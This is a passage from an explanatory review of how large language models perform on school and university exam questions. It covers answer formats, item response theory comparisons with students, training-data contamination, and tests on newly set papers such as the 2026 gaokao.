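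The problems the model solved also differed between the two formats. Agreement between the formats, corrected for chance, was only 0.26 out of a possible 1. In 85% of the cases where the results differed, the model picked the right option from the list but failed to give the right answer without it.

Options help test-takers catch mistakes as well as guess. Chandak and colleagues noticed that models often first worked out an answer as if there were no options. If their answer wasn't on the list, they tried again or considered the options one by one. Students can do this too. In the rainfall item, where the options are 45, 105, 75 and 15 mm, a pupil who gets 55 can see that they have made a mistake.

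Many exam questions don't work without their options. New York's question about which of four examples shows an organism taking in nutrients would have countless correct answers. Chandak and colleagues kept only questions that were specific enough to stand alone and had a single correct answer. This removed more than half of their data and left a larger share of science and mathematics questions. On the remaining questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell by more than 20% across the models they tested when the options were removed, and the best model scored 60%. The models' ranking also changed.

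Free answers also have to be marked, which used to be the main reason to avoid them. Chandak and colleagues gave a second model the expected answer and asked it only whether the first model's answer matched. Recent models agreed with human markers about as well as the humans agreed with each other, but the models did much worse when they weren't given the expected answer.

Eltahir and colleagues made multiple-choice questions harder to answer by elimination. They combined the options for four questions about the same RACE passage into one list of 16 and asked the model to match each question to its answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash's score fell from 96.3% to 92.9%, while the score of the older and smaller Qwen2.5-7B fell from 89.5% to 63.7%. This widened the gap between the two models from 7 points to 29.

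They conclude that the weaker model owed more of its ordinary score to eliminating options, since a model that recognises the right answer should find it in a longer list. The length of the list could also have caused the drop, so they took a different set of reading questions and tried equally long lists in which the wrong options had nothing to do with the passage. Every model did at least as well as on ordinary multiple choice. An option written for one question could also be a fair answer to another, which is harder to rule out. Models that screened the second set for this problem flagged 7.5% of the questions.

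### Replacing the right answer with "none of the others"

Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers" and kept the wrong ones. To choose this answer, a model has to reject every other option, because it can't rely on remembering which words go with the question. The researchers argue that this separates reasoning from memorisation.

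The experiment used MMLU and 950 previously unpublished questions from a Spanish university's entrance course for people over 25. The newest models tested were from early 2025. After the change, accuracy on the Spanish questions fell from 93% to 79% for OpenAI's o3-mini, from 89% to 62% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 68% to 10% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. On average, the models lost about half of their accuracy on the entrance questions and 57% of it on MMLU in English.

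The drop is real, but memorisation is only one possible cause. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 10%, far below what random guessing would give. Sánchez Salido and colleagues point out that "none of the others" is usually a wrong answer in exams, so a model may have learned to avoid it. A model that does this will do badly even on questions it can answer by reasoning.

Replacing the correct option with "None of the other answers" can also spoil a question. If an item asks which of four objects conducts electricity best, and the replacement removes the iron nail, one of the other three objects becomes the best conductor listed, so the new option is arguably wrong. The researchers removed questions that already had options such as "all of the above", but that filter wouldn't catch this problem.

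The paper's comparison of languages doesn't support the memorisation account either. If models were recalling the questions, their scores should fall more when the question is in its original language, because they are less likely to have seen the translation. The paper reports this pattern in its abstract, but its averages show slightly larger losses in translation. On MMLU, which was written in English, the average loss was 56.9% in English and 58.4% in Spanish. On the entrance questions, which were written in Spanish, it was 49.8% in Spanish and 50.2% in English.

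In this test "none of the others" is always correct, so a model that chose it every time would score 100%. Eltahir and colleagues avoided this by offering "none of these" as an option on every question and removing the right answer from only two in five. They used long reading passages from a benchmark that doesn't come from school exams. When the right answer was missing, Gemini 3.8 Flash still picked a wrong option 10% of the time, and Qwen3-32B did so 52% of the time. Gemini 3.8 Flash also chose "none" on 18% of the questions that did include the right answer. The 2025 test can't detect a model's tendency to choose "none" wrongly, and that tendency would raise the model's score.

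The wording also matters. Qwen3-32B's rate of wrong answers on the unanswerable questions rose from 52% to 78% when the researchers mentioned the answer "none" only in the instructions and didn't print it as an option.

### New wording and new numbers

Researchers can also change only the numbers. For the rainfall item, they could write a template in which J, M and A stand for the rainfall in January, March and April. The right answer is A − M, and the wrong options are A + M, A and A − J. A program can then produce as many versions as needed. A model that subtracts correctly should get them all right, while one that has memorized "45 mm" should fail when the answer changes.

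The new versions have to be as hard as the old one. Subtracting 30 from 75 is easier than subtracting 37 from 83, so a model might fail the second version because the arithmetic is harder. Examiners often choose convenient numbers, as in the AIME, and random replacements will usually be less convenient. Some values also make two options correct, as when January and March have the same rainfall and A − J equals A − M.

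Sánchez Salido and colleagues review several such experiments, all on models from early 2025 or before. In 2024, Srivastava and colleagues made versions of the MATH problems with changeable numbers. They called the difference between a model's accuracy on the original and new problems the "reasoning gap". In the same year, Mirzadeh and colleagues changed school-level word problems written for a benchmark, and found that adding irrelevant details reduced models' performance more than changing the numbers did. An earlier study found that typing errors made models worse at mathematics problems. Models have become much better at mathematics since then, so these results are poor evidence of how a current model would perform.

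Rewording an item can also make comparisons between models and students invalid. For example, "How much more rain fell in April than in March?" could become "By how many millimetres did April's rainfall exceed March's?" The change might not affect a language model, but some eleven-year-olds won't know the word "exceed", so the item facility from the original version would no longer apply to the new one. Bean and colleagues recommend including several versions of a question to find out how sensitive a model is to wording. An evaluator can then use the original version for the comparison with students and the others to check whether the model's answer is stable.

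### One result, two explanations

If a score falls when researchers remove or change one feature of an exam item, that feature affects the test taker's performance. The fall doesn't establish which skill the test measures, and the argument over the SAT shows how difficult it can be to identify that skill.

Katz and colleagues concluded from the correlation between results with and without the passages that SAT reading scores depend substantially on things other than understanding the passages. Freedle and Kostin (1996), in *Construct Validity of the Scholastic Assessment Test*, saw a similar correlation as evidence in the test's favour. They found that students without a passage guess better when they see more questions about it, because they can combine the clues. The difficulty of each item also gets closer to its difficulty with the passage. They argued that students look for a coherent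 theme with or without the passage, and that this is part of what a reading test should measure.

Freedle and Kostin had also tried to predict the difficulty of reading items from 65 features, 46 about the passage and 19 about the question. The passage features explained much of the variation in difficulty, sometimes more than half, and the question features explained little. *The SAT Reading Task in Question*, a reply from Katz's side, describes this result as the basis for Freedle and Kostin's claim that Katz and colleagues had exaggerated. Both sides could be partly right, because the passage can determine which items are hard even if students can answer many of them without it.

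Researchers now disagree about language models in much the same way. Chandak and colleagues treat answering correctly from the options alone as a shortcut that makes multiple-choice scores less valid. Balepur and colleagues reply that working out a missing question from four possible answers takes knowledge and reasoning, which may be what the test was meant to measure. That defence is reasonable for a science test, because a model needs to know some science to infer the question, but it is weaker for a reading test, which is meant to measure whether the test taker can understand a particular text.

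Two models can also lose the same number of marks but earn the rest in different ways. Suppose both score 90% with the passages and 60% without them. One may have remembered some of the questions from its training data, while the other inferred the answers from the options. Giving both models new questions, again without the passages, would help to separate these explanations because only the first model should do much worse, though it wouldn't show how well either model reads.

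## Comparing models' answers with students' answers, item by item

Researchers can also leave the items unchanged and check whether models and students get the same ones wrong. Two test takers can both score 75% and miss different questions. If models tend to miss the items that students find hard, an evaluator has some reason to interpret a model's score as a teacher would interpret a student's. If the order of difficulty differs, a model that matches a student's score probably doesn't have the same ability as the student.

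*Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, by Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, compares 931 students with six chatbots on a 22-item high school chemistry test. The chatbots were an older and a newer one from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and each took the test 20 times. The averages were close, at about 71% for the students and 76% for the chatbots, but the results on single items were often far apart. The table shows six of the items.

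| Item | Students correct | Chatbots correct |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 91.8% | 47.9% |
| 9 | 92.4% | 100.0% |
| 15 | 78.3% | 36.5% |
| 17 | 48.4% | 97.9% |
| 20 | 55.2% | 100.0% |
| 22 | 65.8% | 24.0% |

Across all 22 items, the correlation between the students' and the chatbots' success rates is about −0.07. On this test, how hard students found an item is practically no help in predicting how hard the chatbots found it.

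### A curve for every item

In item response theory (IRT), the three-parameter model gives the chance, P, that a person answers an item correctly:

P = c + (1 − c)/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The person's ability, θ (theta), is usually on a scale where the average student is at 0 and the standard deviation is 1. The item's difficulty, b, is on the same scale. The guessing parameter, c, is the chance that someone of very low ability gets the item right, often around 0.25 with four options. The discrimination, a, sets how steeply the chance of success rises as ability passes the item's difficulty.

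Suppose an average student (θ = 0) answers three items with a = 1 and c = 0.25. For the easy item, with b = −1, exp(−1) is 0.37, so P = 0.25 + 0.75/1.37, or about 0.80. For the middle item, with b = 0, P = 0.25 + 0.75/2, or about 0.63. For the hard item, with b = 1, exp(1) is 2.72 and P is about 0.45. If a were 2 instead of 1, the student's chance would rise to 0.91 on the easy item and fall to 0.34 on the hard one.

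A graph of P against θ is the item's characteristic curve. The Rasch model is a simpler version with a = 1 and c = 0, so its items differ only in difficulty.

Statisticians estimate a, b and c from the answers of many students, then use these parameters to find the θ that best explains one test taker's answers. In *Evaluating Large Language Models through Multidimensional Item Response Theory*, Taschetto and Fileto estimated the ability of ten models this way, using the official item parameters from ENEM, Brazil's national exam for school leavers. DeepSeek R1 answered 75.4% of the items correctly and GPT-4o 74.9%, but R1's estimated ability was 1.27 and GPT-4o's was 1.73. GPT-4o Mini answered only 63.1% correctly, but its estimated ability was 1.20, close to R1's.

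Such differences arise because the three-parameter model's estimates depend on which items a test taker got right. Someone who misses easy items and gets hard ones right receives less credit for the hard ones, since those answers may have been lucky guesses. This is sensible for students but may be a mistake for a language model, which may really know the answer to an item that students find hard and still fail one that they find easy. The ability estimates are only meaningful if the students' curves also describe the models, and Taschetto and Fileto left checking the fit for future work.

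### Comparing test takers of equal ability

A difference between two groups on one item doesn't show that the item works differently for them, since one group may just be better at the subject. *Checking Equity*, a tutorial for people who write science tests, shows that groups can have different total scores even when no item is biased. Analysts who look for differential item functioning (DIF) therefore compare only test takers of similar ability. An item with DIF violates measurement invariance.

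The usual proxy for ability is the rest score, the number of correct answers on all the other items. Suppose 100 students and 10 chatbot runs have the same rest score, and 80 of the students but only 4 of the chatbot runs get the item right. The students' odds are 80/20 = 4 and the chatbots' odds are 4/6 = 0.67, so the odds ratio is 6. The Mantel–Haenszel method calculates this ratio at several levels of ability and combines the results into one ratio. By a common convention, a ratio below 1.5 is negligible and a ratio of 2 or more is large. When the chatbots do better, the ratio is below 1 and the limits are inverted to 1/1.5 and 1/2.

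Logistic regression can also detect a gap that changes with ability. Zeinfeld and colleagues used the equation

log(P/(1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁R + β₂G + β₃RG

where R is the rest score and G is 0 for a student and 1 for a chatbot. If β₂ differs from zero and β₃ doesn't, one group has an advantage of the same size, in log-odds, at every level of ability. If β₃ differs from zero, the advantage grows, shrinks or even reverses as ability rises.

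On the chemistry test, the regression flagged ten of the 22 items. The chatbots did better than students with similar rest scores on four of these and worse on six. Zeinfeld and colleagues also tested the quantitative section of a university entrance exam, which more than 4,800 people had taken. There the regression flagged ten of the 40 items, six in the chatbots' favour. The Mantel–Haenszel method flagged 17 items in chemistry and 29 in the entrance exam. The number of items with DIF therefore depends heavily on the method and on the minimum difference that counts.

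When nearly half of the items show DIF, the matching itself becomes doubtful. A student and a chatbot with the same rest score are equally able only if most of the other items work the same way for both. With this many flagged items, the rest score may represent a different mixture of skills in each group. Test makers face a milder form of this problem when they compare boys with girls, because they usually find only a few such items and can remove them before matching again.

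The chatbots also received each test as a single PDF with figures and formulas and returned a list of answers, so some of the differences may come from how well they read the page. Item 15 could be hard for them because of its chemistry or a diagram, and a DIF statistic can't distinguish the two.

### Answer patterns that do not fit

DIF is about items. Person-fit statistics use the same curves to check whether one test taker's pattern of answers is plausible.

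For the average student in the worked example, the chance of getting the two easier items right and the hardest wrong is 0.80 × 0.63 × 0.55, or about 0.28. The chance of getting the two harder items right and the easiest wrong is 0.20 × 0.63 × 0.45, or about 0.06. Both patterns score two out of three, but the first is almost five times as likely. One kind of person-fit statistic adds up the logarithms of the probabilities of each answer over the whole test and compares the sum with what is normal for someone of that ability. An unusually low value may mean that the student copied, guessed or lost their place on the answer sheet.

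Chatbots can produce such patterns too. Hanson and Sorenson used Rasch fit statistics on multiple-choice chemistry exams at Florida State University (FSU) to detect students who cheat with ChatGPT. According to FSU, ChatGPT sometimes got every easier question wrong and every hard one right, and the researchers could identify its answers with almost 100% accuracy. *Applying Item Response Theory to Distinguish Between Human and Generative AI Responses* (Strugatski and Alexandron, 2024) also proposes an IRT method for finding chatbot answers in multiple-choice tests. This research is about cheating, but it also matters for benchmarks, because if software can recognise a chatbot by its pattern of answers, the ability estimate from those answers is a poor summary of what the chatbot can do.

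The best-known claim of misfit on a school exam comes from Lei, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *GAOKAO-EVAL*. They gave that year's gaokao papers to models such as Qwen2-72B, Mixtral and GPT-4o, and compared the share of marks the models earned on each question with a Rasch curve. The curve fitted very badly, with an R² of −0.23, which means its squared error was 23% larger than that of always predicting the average. The models' scores hardly fell as the questions got harder, and they varied widely among questions of similar difficulty.

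Lei and colleagues concluded that high scores did not reflect human-like ability. However, their difficulty ratings came from experts' annotations and language models' pairwise judgements, combined using the Elo rating system from chess, rather than from students' answers. The combined ratings agreed closely with the experts' (a correlation of up to 0.94), but this doesn't show how well they match students' results. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*, cite research from 1998 in which experts' estimates of difficulty agreed only moderately with the real values.

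The researchers also had no student scores to plot on the same graph. Students' marks might have fitted the curve badly too, especially since the Rasch model makes no allowance for guessing and the papers include multiple-choice questions. The study shows that the 2024 models' marks had little relation to how hard experts and other models rated the questions, but it gives much weaker evidence that the models differed from students.

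### Are the same items hard?

Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, used 1,053 multiple-choice items for which they knew what share of test takers had chosen each option. Of these, 549 came from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a survey of American pupils in grades 4, 8 and 12 (252 in reading, 204 in US history and 93 in economics). The other 504 were reading items from Cambridge exams for learners of English.

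The researchers tested 18 open models from four families, with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), so all of them were much weaker than the best models of 2026. For each item, the researchers recorded the probability that the model gave to each of the letters A to D, rather than a single answer, and averaged it over four orders of the options. This gives a graded measure of difficulty even when the model's most likely answer is right.

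The larger models usually gave nearly all the probability to one option, while students' answers were more spread out. To correct for this, Säuberli and colleagues adjusted the temperature, a setting that controls how evenly the probability is spread across the options. For example, a temperature of 4 turns probabilities of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% into about 51%, 16%, 16% and 16%. For each model and set of items, they chose the temperature that brought the model's answers closest to the students' answers. They then measured the similarity on the same items, so the results are a best case for the models.

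Even so, the correlations between the models' probability of a correct answer and the item facility were modest. They were highest on the Cambridge items at level B1 (intermediate), ranging from 0.32 to 0.56 across the models, so the models' confidence accounted for about 10% to 31% of the variation in how hard those items were for learners. Larger models did not do clearly better than smaller ones.

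Säuberli and colleagues also used NAEP's official IRT parameters to calculate an average pupil's chance of answering each item correctly. These predictions correlated almost perfectly with real pupils' results, but only weakly with the models' probabilities. On some fourth-grade history items, the correlations were negative, meaning that several models' probabilities tended to be higher on items that pupils found harder.

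One possible reason is that history questions mostly require remembering facts, and a fact that nine-year-olds rarely know may appear often on the internet. In a reading test, everything needed is in the passage, and a long or subtle passage may make an item harder for both students and models. But the history and economics items also had more images, which the models received as written descriptions. The negative results come from small sets of items, and a few would occur by chance among so many comparisons.

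The models' wrong answers resembled the students' even less. Säuberli and colleagues compared each model with a simple rule that gives the correct option a fixed probability and splits the rest equally between the wrong ones. Only a few very large models came closer to the students' answers than this rule did, and only on the B1 items. The models mostly didn't favor the wrong options that students chose. Changing the temperature can't fix this, because it never changes which wrong option a model gives the highest probability.

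Liu, Bhandari and Pardos (2024), in *Leveraging LLM-Respondents for Item Evaluation*, found a much closer match for some models. They gave 20 algebra questions to six models, 150 times each, and compared the questions' estimated difficulty with results from American college students. The rank correlation was 0.87 for GPT-3.5, 0.78 for GPT-4, 0.32 for Llama 3 and −0.07 for Llama 2. For comparison, difficulties estimated from 50 of the students had a correlation of 0.89 with those from the whole group, although the whole group included those 50.

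All 20 questions came from one textbook lesson on linear equations. In such a narrow topic, the harder questions may be those with more steps, which would make them harder for almost anyone. Llama 3 had the highest average ability of the six models but one of the poorest matches with the students, so being good at algebra didn't ensure that a model had difficulty with the same questions as they did.

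Researchers can go further when an examining board publishes every candidate's answers, as Brazil does for ENEM. *Examining the Behavior of LLM Architectures* (Locatelli, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and MariTalk, a Brazilian model, with candidates from eight socioeconomic levels on the 2022 exam. The researchers concluded that the models' answers didn't represent any group of students. The answers looked most like those of wealthier students at first, but the researchers attributed this mainly to wealthier students, like the models, getting more questions right.

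An invented example shows how accuracy can create this impression. Suppose 60% of students choose the right answer to a five-option question, 25% choose option B and the rest divide equally between the other three. A model gives 60% to the right answer, 25% to option D and 5% to each of the others. The two distributions are identical on three of the five options, but the most common wrong answer is B for the students and D for the model. Researchers need to compare the wrong answers separately to find out whether models and students make the same mistakes.

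Locatelli and colleagues also found that the models' answers were closest to students' answers in natural sciences and mathematics, where the models did worst. When a model was uncertain, it spread its probability over several options, much as a large group of students spreads its answers. A model can therefore score higher on a measure of overall similarity because it is worse at answering the questions.

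### The same item in another language

Models' answers alone can show that an item's difficulty can change. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, looked for DIF between translations of the same item. They used MGSM, which has 250 school-level mathematics problems in 11 languages, and a selection of 400 MMLU questions in seven languages. About 100 models with fewer than 20 billion parameters answered every version.

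The models were better in some languages than in others, so the researchers first put the item difficulties on a common scale. Their anchors were the quarter of the items whose difficulty rank changed least between languages. If an item became harder in Swahili by the same amount as the anchors, they attributed the change to the language as a whole. They counted an item as showing DIF only if its difficulty changed significantly more or less than that of the anchors.

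On average, 48.3% of the tested MGSM items and 31.8% of the tested MMLU items differed in difficulty from their English versions. Swahili had the highest shares, at 63% for MGSM (tied with Telugu) and 69% for MMLU. For the items that differed, the typical shift changed the chance of a correct answer by about 38 percentage points. The shares exclude the anchor items, which the researchers chose for their stability. If all items were counted, the averages would be closer to 36% for MGSM and 24% for MMLU.

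These groups are language versions answered by the same models, so the study doesn't directly test whether models resemble students. It does matter for translated exam benchmarks. A student's result on the original item is a poor guide to how hard the translation is, even if models and students don't otherwise differ. An item's difficulty may change because the translation is bad or because the models don't know a particular Swahili word. Dhar and colleagues recommend checking items one by one, since a translated benchmark can rank models in much the same order as the original even when many of its items have changed.

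### Predicting what students find hard

Finding an item hard is different from knowing that students will find it hard. An experienced teacher can answer every question on a paper and still predict which ones the class will get wrong. Test makers would like language models to make such predictions, because trials with students are slow and expensive.

In *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026) asked ten models to rate the difficulty of 1,031 ENEM items from 1 to 10, using up to eight wordings of the request, and compared the ratings with the official IRT difficulties. Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked the items most accurately, with a rank correlation of 0.37. Llama 3 had the smallest typical error, 1.40 points, but giving every item the average difficulty would have produced an error of 1.19.

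Most of the models underestimated the items' difficulty, and about 92% of the largest errors were underestimates. Adding a constant to every rating would correct much of this, but wouldn't improve the models' ranking of the items by difficulty. The models also missed some of what makes an item easier for students. In mathematics, students did better on items with diagrams or tables than on items without them, while the models' ratings were about the same for both. This comparison isn't quite fair, because the models received the items in English translation, with descriptions in place of the images.

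More capable models may be worse at judging item difficulty, because nearly every item is easy for them. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) tested models on items from a large reading and writing test. GPT-4.1's estimates agreed most closely with the real difficulty levels, scoring 0.578 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The newer GPT 5.4 tended to underestimate difficulty, and all the language models had trouble recognising the hard items.

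Models match students' results much better when researchers give them information about students. *Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model trained on real answers from a set of 754,000 responses to 275 English items. The model's simulated answers followed the students' curves closely. Zhou and colleagues did no extra training. They used 15 questions on subtracting fractions and told the model which of five skills, such as borrowing from the whole number, each imaginary student had mastered. With Gemini 3.0 Flash in its reasoning mode, the correlation with the real order of difficulty was 0.24 without these skill profiles and 0.86 with random profiles. It reached 0.90 when each profile was as common as it is among real students.

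These methods may save test makers a lot of work, but they don't make comparisons between a model's own score and a student's any more valid. A model that can imitate a pupil who hasn't learned to borrow in subtraction may make none of that pupil's mistakes when it isn't imitating anyone. The poor predictions in the Brazilian study also don't show that the models would have had difficulty with different items from the students, because Brant and colleagues asked the models to rate the items, not answer them.

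### When there are hardly any mistakes to compare

All these comparisons need wrong answers, and strong models give few on school exams. Suppose a model misses three items on a 60-item paper, and all three are among the 20 that students found hardest. This would happen by chance about one time in 30, so it is some evidence that the same items are hard for the model. With only two mistakes, the chance rises to about one in nine. If the model makes no mistakes, there is no evidence either way.

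Nearly perfect scores also make ability estimates unreliable. OpenAI's o3 answered all the human sciences items in Taschetto and Fileto's study correctly and received an ability estimate of 2.69 on the scale for that subject. A higher ability always fits a perfect score slightly better, so the answers alone set no upper limit. The estimate stops at 2.69 because the method also assumes that test takers' abilities follow a bell curve centred on the average student, and this assumption has no justification for a model. The same caution applies to the percentiles that Zhou and colleagues report in *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?* (2025), where strong models reached the 95th to 99th percentile of students on some NAEP tests.

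Evaluators can use a more sensitive measure than whether an answer is right or wrong. One is the probability the model assigns to the correct option, but companies don't always let users see it. Lei and colleagues suggested using the length of the model's reasoning instead, on the grounds that items that are harder for the model should produce longer reasoning. They reported that this reduced the mismatch for OpenAI's o1. But length may also reflect how much calculation or checking an item needs, so evaluators would have to compare it with actual errors before relying on it.

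Weaker models make more mistakes, but results from them may not apply to stronger ones. Models also aren't a random sample of any population. Säuberli and colleagues found that the models resembled one another much more than they resembled students, and that models of similar size were especially alike. If 18 such models all find an item easy, the result is much less informative than it would be from 18 unrelated test takers. *LLMs as Math Examinees*, a conference abstract from April 2026, describes a plan to test 300 models on TIMSS, an international survey of school mathematics and science. Because many models derive from a few originals, those 300 may amount to far fewer independent test takers.

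Running one model many times doesn't solve this. In the algebra study, ability estimates for 150 runs of the same model had a standard deviation of between 0.29 and 0.58, compared with 0.98 for the students. Repeated runs do show how much a model's answers vary by chance. But a statistical test that treats the 120 chatbot papers in the chemistry study as 120 separate test takers will make the differences look more certain than they are.

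An exam can still be useful for testing models when they find different items hard than students do. Some of what makes an item hard for students, such as running out of time, has nothing to do with the subject. Differences can also come from content that belongs in the test. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025) analysed 42,180 items from American state tests and found that many of the words linked to differential item functioning (DIF) between groups of students came from small topics that the test makers had included on purpose, so removing every item with DIF would have removed part of the curriculum.

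How much the difference matters depends on the claim. A claim that a model reads as well as a student at the 80th percentile requires the items to work in the same way for both, and most evidence so far suggests that they don't. To compare models only with one another, an evaluator can estimate the items' difficulty from the models' own answers, as Dhar and colleagues did. A high difficulty parameter (b) then means that those models tended to get the item wrong, and the scale has to be checked again when much stronger models take the test.

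## Models sitting newly set papers: exposure, marking and grades

A model can answer an exam question correctly because the question was in its training data, and neither its total score nor its pattern of mistakes reliably shows this. Some researchers therefore test models on whole papers that are unlikely to have been in the training data. A few also ask examiners to mark the answers, so that a model's result goes through the same steps as a student's.

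### How exam papers get into training data

Developers train language models partly on text from the internet, where past papers are easy to find. Examining boards publish them so that students can practise, and teachers and tutoring firms add worked solutions. If people have copied, translated and explained a question on several websites, a model's training data may include many versions of it. This makes contamination a particular risk for exam benchmarks. A model can learn from the same published answers that let evaluators score the exam with little effort.

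Developers have often used publicly available exam papers when presenting a new model. Meta took the SAT questions for *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) from eight tests in the 2018 edition of the official study guide, so the questions had been public for about six years.

Test questions can also get into training data by accident. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI discovered that it had mixed parts of BIG-bench, a public collection of tasks for language models, into GPT-4's training data, so it left BIG-bench out of its results. For school and professional exams, it scored GPT-4 with and without the questions it knew the model had seen, and reported the lower score. This method covers the copies a developer can find, but paraphrases and translations are harder to find than exact copies. *ChatGPT Participates in a Computer Science Exam* (2023) points out that OpenAI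 had not made its exam data available, so outsiders could not easily repeat the check.

### Papers newer than the model

The most direct protection against exposure is to use an exam paper that didn't exist when the developer released the model. Lei and colleagues did this with the June 2024 gaokao, accepting only models released before 6 June. The people who write the gaokao spend two months in a sealed environment, and the researchers collected the papers online as soon as the exam was over. They then compared the results with a Rasch curve.

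A downloadable model is a fixed copy, so it can't learn questions written later. This is less certain for an online model, because the company can update it without changing its name. Lei and colleagues say they tested only open models, but their list includes GPT-4o, which OpenAI runs on its own computers.

Practice on old papers can also help a model with a new one. WQX, one of the models in the study, was trained by the researchers on a special collection of gaokao material and scored 84.94% on GAOKAO-Bench, a benchmark of earlier papers. It could not have remembered the 2024 questions, but it had more practice with their style than a general model. Students practise on past papers too, so this isn't cheating, but a comparison between WQX and a general model partly measures preparation.

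*Evaluating Large Language Models on the 2026 Korean CSAT Mathematics Exam* relies on similar secrecy. The exam's writers and reviewers enter a confidential facility about 40 days before the test and give up electronic devices and all contact with the outside. The 554,174 candidates took the exam on 13 November 2025. These precautions keep the questions secret only until that morning. An evaluator who waits a few weeks, or lets the model search the web, may be testing whether the model can find a published solution. The MathArena project uses new mathematics competitions in the same way, including the AIME from 2025 onwards.

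Takami and colleagues tested GPT-5 on Japanese papers from 2022, which had been public for years by then. They propose adding later years to the dataset and holding back the papers that students sat after a model's training ended. This costs nothing extra for a ministry that sets an exam every year, but the evaluator needs to know when the training ended, and companies don't always say.

### Papers with unpublished answers

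Another way to avoid contamination is to use exams whose answers have stayed private. Sánchez Salido and colleagues built UNED-ACCESS 2024, the source of the Spanish questions in their "none of the others" test, from exams that a Spanish university set between 2009 and 2022. It has 1,003 multiple-choice questions in 11 subjects. The university doesn't usually release the answers, which only the teachers of each course can see. Professional translators produced an English version.

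The researchers gave 12 models the English version and 2,822 public school-level MMLU questions on similar subjects. They used the same instructions for both sets and corrected the scores for guessing, so random answers would earn 0 and a perfect score is 1. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Unpublished questions | Public MMLU questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.79 | 0.78 | +0.01 |
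| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.64 | 0.69 | −0.05 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.60 | 0.52 | +0.08 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.41 | 0.23 | +0.18 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.32 | 0.13 | +0.19 |

Nine of the 12 models scored higher on the unpublished questions than on MMLU, two scored lower and one scored the same. The average score was 0.55 on the unpublished set and 0.50 on MMLU. If the models had memorised many MMLU answers, they should have done worse on the unpublished questions.

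This doesn't show that MMLU was free of contamination. Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that the Spanish exams may be easier on average. Weak models gained the most, as one might expect if the set contained more easy questions. The researchers also suspect indirect contamination, because some questions may recur from year to year and the models may have seen variations. They searched the web and found no organised collection of answers, but they did find a few PDFs of the exams with the right answers highlighted in pen, mostly from private academies that coach candidates. They didn't measure how much of the set had leaked in this way.

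The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.98. The researchers take this to mean that contamination may not matter much for general knowledge, at least when comparing models. That is reasonable for ranking the models, but the correlation would still be 0.98 if remembered answers had added 0.10 to every model's MMLU score, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change a correlation.

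Testing a model can expose a private set of questions. If the model runs on a company's computers, the evaluator has to send the company the questions, so they stay unseen only if the company doesn't train on them.

### Why a lower score on a new paper may not mean contamination

Evaluators often give a model an old paper and a new one and treat the difference in scores as a measure of contamination, but the new paper may be harder. If a new model gets 90% on an exam's 2023 paper and 80% on the 2026 paper, it may have remembered some of the 2023 answers, or the 2026 questions may be more difficult.

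A model older than both papers can help separate these explanations. Suppose such a model gets 70% on the 2023 paper and 62% on the 2026 one. It can't have seen either, so its 8-point drop comes from the papers themselves or from chance. The new model dropped 10 points, which leaves about 2 for contamination to explain. This assumes that a change in difficulty affects both models equally. The evaluator could use the students' averages for the two years instead, but the items hard for students are often not the ones hard for models, so the correction would be rougher.

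Chance alone can produce a large difference between a model's scores on two papers. If each paper has 30 questions, as a candidate's mathematics paper does in the Korean exam, the standard error of an 80% score is √(0.8 × 0.2/30), or 7.3 percentage points. For a 90% score it is 5.5 points. The difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 9 points, so a 10-point drop on one pair of papers is weak evidence of a real difference. An evaluator would need several years of papers, or several exams, to detect a moderate amount of contamination.

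*GPT takes the SAT* (2024) uses language models as a fixed standard for measuring how the SAT's difficulty has changed over the years. This works only if the models are equally unfamiliar with every year's test. If they have seen more copies of the old tests than of the recent ones, the old tests will look easier than they were.

### Eight models take the 2026 gaokao

The Guangzhou newspaper Yangcheng Evening News ran one of the fullest recent tests on a new set of papers. Its June 2026 report, *广东高考放榜，大模型“高考全科”测评*, gives the results of eight models in all the main subjects of the gaokao. Five of the models were Chinese (four leading models and GLM-5.2), and the other three were ChatGPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

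Candidates in Guangdong take Chinese, mathematics and English, then either physics or history, and two further subjects. The newspaper used the most common combinations. With physics, chemistry and biology, Claude Opus 4.8 and iFlytek's Spark X2 shared first place with 708 marks out of 750. With history, politics and geography, only Spark X2 scored above 700. The newspaper put both winning scores in the range of the top candidates whose results the province does not publish.

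Each model received the same prompt, ran in its deepest reasoning mode and gave one answer, with no follow-up questions or human editing. Two experienced teachers independently marked the essays and other written answers without knowing which model had produced them.

The question papers were less reliable. The newspaper pieced the questions together by cross-checking several versions from the internet, and warned that they might not fully match the real ones. It couldn't get a complete Guangdong geography paper in time, so it used one from Shandong that it judged to be close in difficulty and style. The comparison between models is still fair because they all answered the same questions, but their history totals aren't exactly comparable with those of Guangdong candidates.

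The newspaper used the models' web versions and doesn't say that it turned off web search. It had found the questions online, so a model that could search might have found solutions there too. The test is therefore good evidence that these models can produce answers worth about 700 marks, but somewhat weaker evidence that they did so unaided.

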